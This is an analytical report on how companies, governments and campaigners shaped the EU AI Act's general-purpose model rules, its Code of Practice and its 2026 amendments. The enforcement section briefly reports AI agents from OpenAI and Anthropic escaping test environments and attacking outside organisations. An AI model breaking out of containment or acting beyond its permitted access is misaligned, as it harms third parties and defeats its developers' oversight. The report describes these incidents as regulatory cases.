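Outside experts had asked for rules on the models themselves. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises an April 2023 brief, signed by more than 50 people and organisations, by researchers including Amba Kak, Timnit Gebru and Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz. They argued that companies building products on a model cannot remove its flaws, so the law had to cover its development. They also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, as the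 Council's text allowed. Parliament's position met both requests, but it used a narrower term, while the experts preferred the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI.

The brief probably didn't give Parliament the idea. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a mid-April draft that seems to come from Parliament's negotiators, already defines a "foundational model", so they were working on the category when the experts published the brief. The experts may still have made it harder to weaken the rules afterwards.

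### Letters and line edits

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives published an open letter against Parliament's text, according to Fortune (2023). They included the heads of Siemens and Renault and the chief AI scientist of Meta. Most signatories ran companies that would buy AI, such as Carrefour and Danone, but the three founders of Mistral AI, a French start-up building language models, also signed.

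The executives warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and of companies and investors leaving Europe, but their demands were milder than the headlines suggested. In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, they accepted that the law must enforce standard labels on AI-generated content and safety testing of new models before release. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU body to work out the details with business.

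In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute urged lawmakers to put the duties for general-purpose AI in the Act itself instead of leaving them to the Commission (Brakel and Uuk, *FLI Position Paper*, 2023). It wanted outside bodies to check general-purpose systems before sale, and developers to check who their customers were and how they used the system. It also asked for an independent EU agency and access to advanced models for researchers.

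Technology companies were more precise. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of their papers from the Swedish government, including a 134-page table in which Meta set its own wording beside the three institutions' texts. In its *Trilogue recommendations* (2023), Microsoft objected to compulsory independent experts, arguing that there were too few qualified auditors and that it was unclear who would count as one. It had promised to let outside experts audit its most capable new models, but called a blanket rule disproportionate. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the summary of copyrighted data. The US government also sent suggestions in August, including that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

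Companies also had far more access to the Commission. By the group's count, its senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. That gave companies more chances to explain what they wanted, but it doesn't show that officials agreed with them.

### The dispute over two levels

At the trilogue meetings of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested a compromise. All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and only those with a significant impact would face further requirements, such as third-party audits. A source quoted by Open Future said that "size could be a criterion" for identifying the second group.

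Microsoft told governments on 13 October that the law should cover only "the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory took this as proof of inside knowledge, because the press reported the two levels on 17 October. But Open Future quotes an account of the idea written before 6 October, so Microsoft could have read about it in the trade press. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top level.

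France then turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Germany and Italy joined it. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). On 18 November the three governments circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), in which they argued that the risk comes from how people use AI, not from the technology.

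The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of safety tests. There would be no penalties at first, and the EU could introduce them only if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The governments also opposed the two levels because, according to Brussels Signal, they feared that customers would trust European companies less if only the big American ones had to follow a code.

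A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Benifei had already said in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* that leaving foundation models out of the text and delegating the rules might break the deadlock, but that he did not want this.

Many observers blamed Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. In May 2022 France had proposed most of the high-risk requirements for developers of general-purpose AI. Mistral was founded a year later and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised Mistral from its founding, helped organise the executives' letter and said that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. Aleph Alpha raised $500 million in autumn 2023, and Germany's economy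 minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

France's change of mind is good circumstantial evidence that Mistral mattered. It doesn't show how much, because every government had also seen from ChatGPT what was at stake commercially. The governments' main argument was not specific to European start-ups. Microsoft had told the Commission in March to regulate applications and "not the technology", and OpenAI had said much the same in 2022. The governments' paper also didn't entirely suit small companies, since two levels of rules would have spared them the heavier duties.

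Trade associations quickly supported the three governments. On 23 November, DigitalEurope (2023) endorsed limiting the rules to transparency. CCIA Europe and 14 other associations asked for rules on high-risk uses only.

Spain, which chaired the Council, kept the two levels anyway. Its proposal of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), combined legal duties with codes of practice that companies could use to show compliance. Negotiators settled most of the chapter early in the final trilogue in December.

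| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain's proposal, November 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with extra duties | No separate level | Over 10^26 operations, or at least 10,000 business users | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Testing | All models, with independent experts | All models | Models with systemic risk, without compulsory outside experts |
| Summary of training data | Copyrighted data | All content | All content |
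| Open-source models | No exemption | Governments asked whether they could accept one | Exempt from documentation, unless they pose systemic risk |

France thought the computing threshold was too low and the duty to summarise training data too broad. It dropped its last objections only when the governments' ambassadors approved the text in February 2024.

### What the Act requires

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

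Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and they publish its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

The Act defines "systemic risk", a term used in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), as a risk specific to the most capable models that affects the EU market because of their reach, or that could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Regulators can't measure this risk directly, so *Article 51* (European Commission) uses computing power as a first indication. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such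 as multiplying two numbers).

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, while 10,000 such chips working together would need about 12 days. The European Commission estimated in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing such models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold covered it, but Spain's, which was ten times higher, would not have.

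A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the presumption should not apply to that model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and its access to tools (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*). It can change the threshold too, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

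Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The three governments' idea of codes survives as a code of practice that can set out how to do this. But companies that don't follow a code have to prove in another way that they comply with the law, and the Commission can fine companies that break it. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines started a year later.

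Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 conclusion that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements they disliked looks too strong in light of the December deal. The companies got rid of compulsory independent experts, and the duty to deal with environmental damage shrank to recording energy use. But the Act includes the tier for advanced models that Google had wanted to reject, and it requires a training summary that covers more than the copyrighted material Parliament had asked about.

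### The 2021 requests beside the Act

The safety-focused groups that replied to the Commission's 2021 feedback round asked for more than rules on general-purpose AI. The table compares their requests with the 2024 Act. "Cambridge" stands for Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, and "FLI" for the Future of Life Institute.

| Request in 2021 | From | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Address general-purpose AI | Both | Appears, in Articles 51 to 56 |
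| Assess every intended use and foreseeable misuse | FLI | Another form: systemic risks only, for the most capable models |
| Take account of harm to society | Both | Another form: part of the definition of systemic risk, but not a ground for adding high-risk uses |
| Adversarial testing | Cambridge | Another form: compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Let the Commission add computing power to the public database | Cambridge | Another form: providers record it for the authorities |
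| Anonymous incident database | Cambridge | Another form: reports to the AI Office |
| Channel for developers to report concerns | FLI | Another form: EU whistleblower protection |
| Wider ban on manipulation | FLI | In part: covers deceptive techniques and other kinds of significant harm |
| Rewards for people who find faults | Cambridge | Absent |
| Power to add new high-risk areas | Cambridge | Absent |
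| Same rules for companies that delete a model after using its results | Cambridge | Absent |
| Right of affected people to go to court | FLI | Absent: they can complain to an authority |
| Let the AI Board change the Act | FLI | Absent |

Only the groups' broadest and vaguest request appears in the Act as they made it. Lawmakers generally applied the other ideas they adopted to only the few most capable models, while the groups had wanted them to cover high-risk systems or all AI. The Commission still can't add new high-risk areas, though Article 55 places duties on the providers of some of the models behind the AI assistants that worried the Cambridge researchers.

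Adversarial testing looks like the closest match, but by 2023 the idea could have come from many sources. France, Germany and Italy cited it in their paper as something companies were already doing. The 2020 request by Belfield and colleagues to record computing power was closer to the final rule than the 2021 request. But it concerned high-risk systems, and a law that uses computing power as a threshold needs those records anyway.

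The institute's later requests had mixed results. The Act puts the duties in the law itself and drops the Council's disclaimer, as Brakel and Uuk had requested. But it requires no outside check before sale and no monitoring of customers, and the AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. A smaller but more specific match is in the definition of foundation models. Brakel and Uuk had objected to defining them by their "broad data at scale", because future models might learn in simulated environments instead, and the final definition mentions large amounts of data only as an example. Spain said its version was meant to stay "technology-neutral", so it may have noticed the same problem or read their paper.

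### What else could explain the rules

The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation for the rules on general-purpose AI. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links the chapter on general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. The rapporteurs' 2022 draft had ignored such AI, but within four months of ChatGPT's release they wanted to class it as high-risk. However, the Council and Parliament's legal affairs committee had both been moving towards some duties for developers before the release. Without ChatGPT, the Commission would probably have decided on those duties after the Act was adopted. ChatGPT's release probably explains why lawmakers wrote the duties into the Act and aimed them at models, but the subject was already on the agenda, partly because of the campaigning of 2021 and 2022.

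Politics within Parliament explain much of the two-level structure. Its majority had rejected treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, but its negotiators would not accept codes of conduct alone. With two levels, the negotiators got binding rules, and most European developers avoided the strictest ones. This also addressed part of the three governments' complaint.

Some of the vocabulary came from other EU laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022 already required large online platforms to assess "systemic risks", and Brakel and Uuk cited it as a model. Spain's figure of 10,000 business users also appears in the Digital Markets Act, a law on the power of large platforms.

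Rights holders are the most likely source of the copyright rules. Neither safety-focused group asked for such rules in 2021, and the Council's 2022 text did not include them. *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, a note by the law firm Fieldfisher, interprets Parliament's training summary requirement as a response to rights holders' worries about AI companies copying their work. Rights holders also had the most to gain. EU law had let them refuse data mining since 2019, but they could hardly enforce a refusal without knowing what a company had used. This is evidence of motive, but it would take letters or meeting records from early 2023 to show that they proposed the wording.

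On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Four weeks later Spain proposed the same number for the AI Act's computing threshold, so the figure probably came from the order. But the idea of a threshold was already in the April draft, which predates the order by six months and defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold".

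The source of that definition is uncertain, but safety-focused groups are a plausible one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April, 12 members of Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The draft dates from the same weeks. But in its July paper, the institute asked for the same duties for all general-purpose systems. It did not ask for a computing threshold, which in the law exempts most of these systems from the strictest duties.

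## The Code of Practice and the amendments to the Act, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 Act sets out what providers of general-purpose models must achieve, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, but leaves most of the method to a code of practice. The Code's drafters would therefore decide much of what the rules meant in practice. Companies and campaigners who had lost an argument during the negotiations could make it again, first while experts drafted the Code and then from late 2025, when the Commission proposed to amend the Act.

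### Three drafts in four months

The Commission's AI Office held a consultation on the Code in the summer of 2024, which drew almost 430 submissions. Drafting started on 30 September with an online meeting. Nearly 1,000 people from AI developers, other companies, civil society and academia attended (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

The participants joined four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

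| Version | Published | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None |

Participants could comment on actual wording three times, whereas the public had only one such chance in 2021. But participants had little time. The chairs received 354 written comments on the first draft and published the second three weeks after the deadline for comments. They warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might still remove suggestions they had just adopted, and that they might not yet have worked on the passages left unchanged. The third draft came about three weeks late, and the final Code missed the Act's deadline by two months.

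### The companies' own workshops

The chairs also met the providers of general-purpose models separately in each drafting round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described these companies as the Code's "main addressees". The first of these workshops took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Its rules let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the Commission promised to send minutes to everyone involved in the Code.

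Corporate Europe Observatory published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, in the spring of 2025. The two groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, and found that 15 of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. These organisations could not post comments or unmute themselves during meetings. Sources told the investigators that the promised minutes never arrived.

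Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those participants were far more numerous, but they did not have more access to the chairs.

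The Commission had announced the workshops in advance, so the unequal access is not in dispute. The claims about missing minutes and avoided questions come from participants, most of whom the investigators did not name. The Commission had not answered the two groups' questions by the time they published. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) found separate workshops understandable for the companies that would have to apply the rules, but pointed out that civil society did not get the same treatment. Laura Caroli had worked on the Act for the rapporteur Benifei, and Uuk's Future of Life Institute took part in drafting the Code.

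The investigators also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process and summarise written comments. One, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. Another, the think tank CEPS, had paying members including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Both had worked on the Commission's cost estimate for the Act in 2021. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

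Companies also had some leverage because the Code was voluntary. In a confidential paper about the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach", and in February 2025 the company announced that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. Google cast doubt on its own participation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, then promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In April the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to complain about the Code.

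In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of big companies that signed it, which let those companies demand changes in return for signing. They also wrote that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz was well placed to know this, having been a director at the Commission until that year, but he did not explain how he learned it.

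### How discrimination became optional

The list of systemic risks determines which dangers the largest developers have to test for. The second draft put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on that list, alongside dangers such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight. It also had a weaker list of risks that companies could consider. In papers sent to national governments, Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to move discrimination to the weaker list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they made this request in identical words.

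The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory risks. Companies had to examine it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, four compulsory risks remained: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The final Code kept these four.

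According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the chairs argued that developers cannot know all the ways others will use a model, so the companies that build products on it should deal with risks to fundamental rights. Microsoft and OpenAI had been making much the same argument to the EU institutions since 2022. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, whereas much weaker systems can also discriminate.

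The Act already had the same definition in December 2024, when the chairs put discrimination on the compulsory list, so the definition alone can't explain why they changed their minds by March. The companies made a specific request before the third draft, and the chairs granted it in full. This is one of the stronger cases of company influence on the Act, although the chairs received hundreds of comments and others may have made the same point.

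Campaigners tried to reverse the change. The digital rights organisation CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act itself refers to international work that treats bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as risks of these models. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that, as a result of the change, outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had chosen to identify, and the company could refuse to tell its customers about the rest. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to Virkkunen, but assessing the risk of discrimination remained optional.

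Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected from the other direction. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it described two of the remaining compulsory categories as among the most problematic and worried that the draft's weaker transparency rules would hurt smaller organisations.

The list was a good result for safety-focused groups. In 2019 the Commission's expert group had cut its passage on such long-term concerns to a footnote. In 2025 loss of control was one of four risks that every signatory with a highly capable model had to assess. By then the companies were less likely to object. Caroli and Uuk noted that many of them had already published frameworks for managing severe risks under commitments they made in Seoul in 2024.

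### The return of outside evaluators

The negotiators had left Parliament's requirement for independent experts out of the Act, but the chairs revived the idea in the Code's first draft. Signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators, according to the draft text quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

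Industry bodies still opposed outside assessment after the third draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The final Code kept outside assessment with two exemptions, described in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

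The second exemption addresses Microsoft's 2023 objection that there were too few qualified auditors. It excuses companies that have looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find them. The safety-focused groups got a limited version of the outside checks they had requested since 2020, which the Act had left out. The checks apply only to signatories, and the evaluators can test a model but cannot stop its release.

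### Copyright

The lobby group BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code, and a participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted it far more than they resisted outside evaluation. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed signatories to "reasonable copyright due diligence" before they signed a contract for another party's dataset. The second draft added that, for private datasets, they should seek assurances from the supplier that it had followed EU copyright law.

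Google and Microsoft protested that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". Under the third draft, a developer only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a data supplier's web crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, had obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website states what they may not copy. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* compares this with the second draft. A developer buying a collection of books downloaded from a pirate library should have asked under the second draft whether the collection was legal, but under the third it had to ask about the supplier's crawlers, even though the books may not have been collected by a crawler.

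Nina George of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of every copyrighted title that a company had used, because authors cannot otherwise tell whether it respected their refusal to let it use their work. None of the drafts included this.

Some of the softer wording also pleased people outside industry. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends users' rights, had been concerned about rules meant to stop models from producing text or images similar to protected works. It welcomed the third draft's deletion of the measures that applied to the models themselves, but called the copyright transparency rules "watered-down". Anyone who attributes every weakened commitment to companies would therefore include a change that COMMUNIA had also wanted.

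### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the rules on general-purpose models took effect. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 signatories, among them Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. An earlier version listed 28, but the eight no longer listed were all little-known organisations. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed either.

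The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to use another power in the Act to give the Code general validity, which would have made it the official yardstick for Meta too. The Commission did not, and the 2026 amendment removed the power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

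The AI Office also asked for views on other documents that add detail to the Act. Participants in the Code had until 31 January 2025 to comment on the template for the public summary of training data. Other consultations covered guidelines on the bans, general-purpose models and the high-risk category. As with the Code, the Commission asked only how to apply rules already in the Act.

### Who asked for a delay

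On 30 June 2025, 33 founders and backers of European start-ups said in a public letter that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form". Three days later the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose AI. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, which nevertheless signed the Code a few weeks later.

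The Commission held a call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws in September and October 2025. On 19 November it published a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, with a separate proposal for the AI Act. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and Council dropped the flexible start and fixed those two dates.

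The companies' letters came before the proposal and asked for something specific, so they could have caused the delay. But the late standards are a strong competing explanation. The European Parliament's research service records that the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August. They published the first standard in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished. The missed deadlines bore out the concern small companies had raised in 2021 that the law relied too heavily on standards.

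The missing standards explain the pattern of delays better than the letters do. The 46 executives wanted a two-year delay for everything, but the listed high-risk uses got 16 months, regulated products got 12, and general-purpose models, for which the Code was available, got none. The letters may still have made it easier for the Commission to propose a delay rather than an alternative such as temporary guidance.

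### What Parliament and Council changed

The negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but could not agree on AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to a legal briefing on the website Mondaq. They reached a deal on 7 May. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, wrote that it weakened industry's duties, delayed them considerably, and added a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than three times as many as in 2024. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

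The dispute over products ended with a concession on machinery. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. DigitalEurope had asked for this kind of treatment in 2020, and the 2021 draft applied it to vehicles. Medical devices remain under the Act, though the Commission can now switch off individual requirements where another product law already offers equal protection.

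Industry also got a narrower definition of a "safety component", one of the two routes into the high-risk category. A function that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts. Companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI became a duty to take measures to support that understanding.

The delay also gives companies more time to bring products to market under the old rules. High-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements start to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that selling one unit of a model before the deadline is enough, so the manufacturer can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

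Campaigners kept one safeguard that the Commission had wanted to remove. Providers that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules have to register it in the EU database. The Commission had suggested this duty as a compromise in 2023, but in 2025 it proposed to abolish it. The EDPB and the EDPS, the two data protection bodies that had backed campaigners in 2021, advised against this in an opinion of 20 January 2026. Parliament and Council kept the duty but reduced the information that companies have to enter.

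The table follows some of the earlier requests past the adoption of the Act.

| Request | Act, 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with AI in machinery through machinery law (DigitalEurope) | Absent | Granted |
| Outside tests of the most capable models (safety-focused groups) | Absent | In part, for signatories of the Code |
| EU body to supervise AI (Future of Life Institute) | In part: the AI Office, for models | Wider powers, but still not independent |
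| Impact assessment before use (civil society) | In part | Kept, but postponed to December 2027 |
| Registration of exempted systems (compromise in the trilogue) | Granted | Kept, with less detail |
| Bans on harmful uses (civil society) | In part | Kept, with one added |
| Policy on copyright (rights holders) | Granted | Kept, but the Code's drafts became weaker |

The new ban, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to make such content and systems that foreseeably produce it because their makers did not take adequate precautions. The legislators gave the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024 as the reason. The list of bans can therefore grow as well as shrink, although the coalition's larger demands, such as a complete ban on facial recognition in public places, were not revived.

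The AI Office gained the most new responsibility. It now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, so Google's chatbot and the model behind it have the same supervisor. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions.

Critics of the old rules were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. The requirements for most high-risk systems are much the same as in 2024. Anyone seeking further changes has until December 2027.

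### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first known case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

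In October the Commission asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the requests as the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

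The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that some lawyers therefore doubt the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the duty to assess loss of control would not cover a model that escapes before its developer has put it on the market.

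## Studies that compare submissions with the law

The Commission's open calls of 2020 and 2021 produced hundreds of position papers and replies. Following every request through the drafts, the trilogue and the later amendments is too much work for one reader, so researchers use shortcuts, and different shortcuts can give different answers about the same request.

In 2021, the trade association techUK wanted to limit the high-risk category to systems with a high probability of harming someone. The final Act instead exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions.

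In hand-coding, a person writes down the request, reads the law and scores how well they match. techUK's request would probably score "partly granted", though a second person might score it differently. Word statistics use a program to measure how similar the vocabulary of a submission is to that of a law. The program would detect that both texts discuss high risk, but it could not distinguish techUK, which wanted fewer high-risk systems, from a campaign group that wanted more. Software that detects copied passages looks for strings of words that the submission and the law share. It would probably find none, because the exemption's wording is closer to the Council's than to techUK's.

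Some researchers ask negotiators who influenced the outcome, but the answers depend on what the negotiators remember and are willing to admit. Others trace decisions by comparing successive drafts and looking for letters, minutes and meeting records around each change. In this case they would find one exemption in the Council's text of December 2022 and another in Parliament's of June 2023, but would be unable to trace the decision through the trilogue.

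### Sorting 326 position papers by topic

*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares the 2020 position papers with the White Paper and the finished Act. Lake excluded 114 of the 440 papers because they were too short or not in English, including the German paper from Austria's trade union federation.

A program split the remaining 326 papers into sentences, checked each against a list of search patterns, and ignored those that matched nothing. A sentence containing "fundamental rights" counted towards the theme of rights, and one containing "certification" towards the theme of standards. Patterns for explicit demands, such as a moratorium, carried more weight than patterns for descriptive statements. Lake writes that about 9% of sentences matched, but his appendix shows that about half did in a typical paper.

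This gave each paper a profile of how much weight it put on each theme. Lake then grouped the papers using k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to its group's average. He chose six groups and named them after their main concerns: technical governance, rights, innovation and competitiveness, industry, medical safety, and a mixed group. His diagnostic tests did not identify six as the natural number of groups, though using five gave nearly the same results.

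The groups only partly match the types of organisation that wrote the papers. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry group, and NGOs wrote 43.5% of those in the rights group. But the largest group, technical governance, included papers from every type of organisation, most prominently companies and academic institutions.

Lake used cosine similarity to compare the groups with the White Paper and the final Act. It is 1 when two profiles give the themes the same relative weight and 0 when they have no themes in common. All six groups were less similar to the Act than to the White Paper. Similarity fell least for the technical governance papers, followed by the mixed group and then the rights papers. It fell most for the innovation and industry papers.

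Lake concluded that some requests drop out when a policy paper is turned into a law, because a law has to state who must do what and who checks it. Requests for certification or oversight fit that form, but calls for prosperity or an ethical society do not. On this account, it matters little who made the request.

### A simpler explanation

Any EU regulation might have produced much the same result. The theme that grew most between the White Paper and the Act was the one Lake's program identified by the words "governance", "regulation" and "regulatory", and the articles of every EU regulation refer to it throughout as "this Regulation". Submissions that use these words often will therefore seem to have succeeded.

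In an invented example with only two themes, a White Paper gives equal weight to innovation and regulation, and the law that follows gives them 10% and 90%. A trade association's paper with 70% on innovation and 30% on regulation has a similarity of 0.93 to the White Paper but 0.49 to the law, even if the law includes everything the association asked for. A campaign group's paper with 20% on innovation and 80% on regulation rises from 0.86 to 0.99, even if the law includes nothing the group asked for. With more themes, similarity could fall for both papers, as it did for all of Lake's groups, but the association's would still tend to fall further.

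The themes also show what a sentence is about, but not which side it takes. IDEMIA, a French company that sells facial recognition, wrote that citizens should be well informed about the technology's benefits. The program put that sentence under biometrics and surveillance, where it would also put a criticism of facial recognition. It also put a reference to the Catalan Competition Authority under markets and competitiveness, because the name contains the word "competition".

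Lake's method could test the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, the technical governance papers should also score higher than the others when the program compares all the papers with a regulation on an unrelated subject. Lake did not run this comparison, though he recommends applying the method to other digital laws. Comparing the papers with the Commission's 2021 proposal would also help. Lake writes that the pattern was already visible in the proposal, but he analysed only the White Paper and the final Act, so he cannot separate the effect of legal drafting from that of three years of negotiation.

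His results also show how far each group fell, which is different from how close it ended up. The White Paper strongly emphasized innovation, so the innovation papers probably started close to it and had further to fall.

Enforceability may still partly explain which requests succeeded. Of the expert group's seven requirements, the Commission left only societal and environmental well-being out of the binding rules, and that is probably the hardest to write as an obligation. But some enforceable requests failed too. A complete ban on facial recognition in public places would be simpler to write and enforce than the Act's partial ban. The impact assessment that civil society wanted was as enforceable in 2021, when the Commission had just rejected it, as in 2023, when Parliament adopted it, so enforceability can't explain the change.

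### An early count and a better use for it

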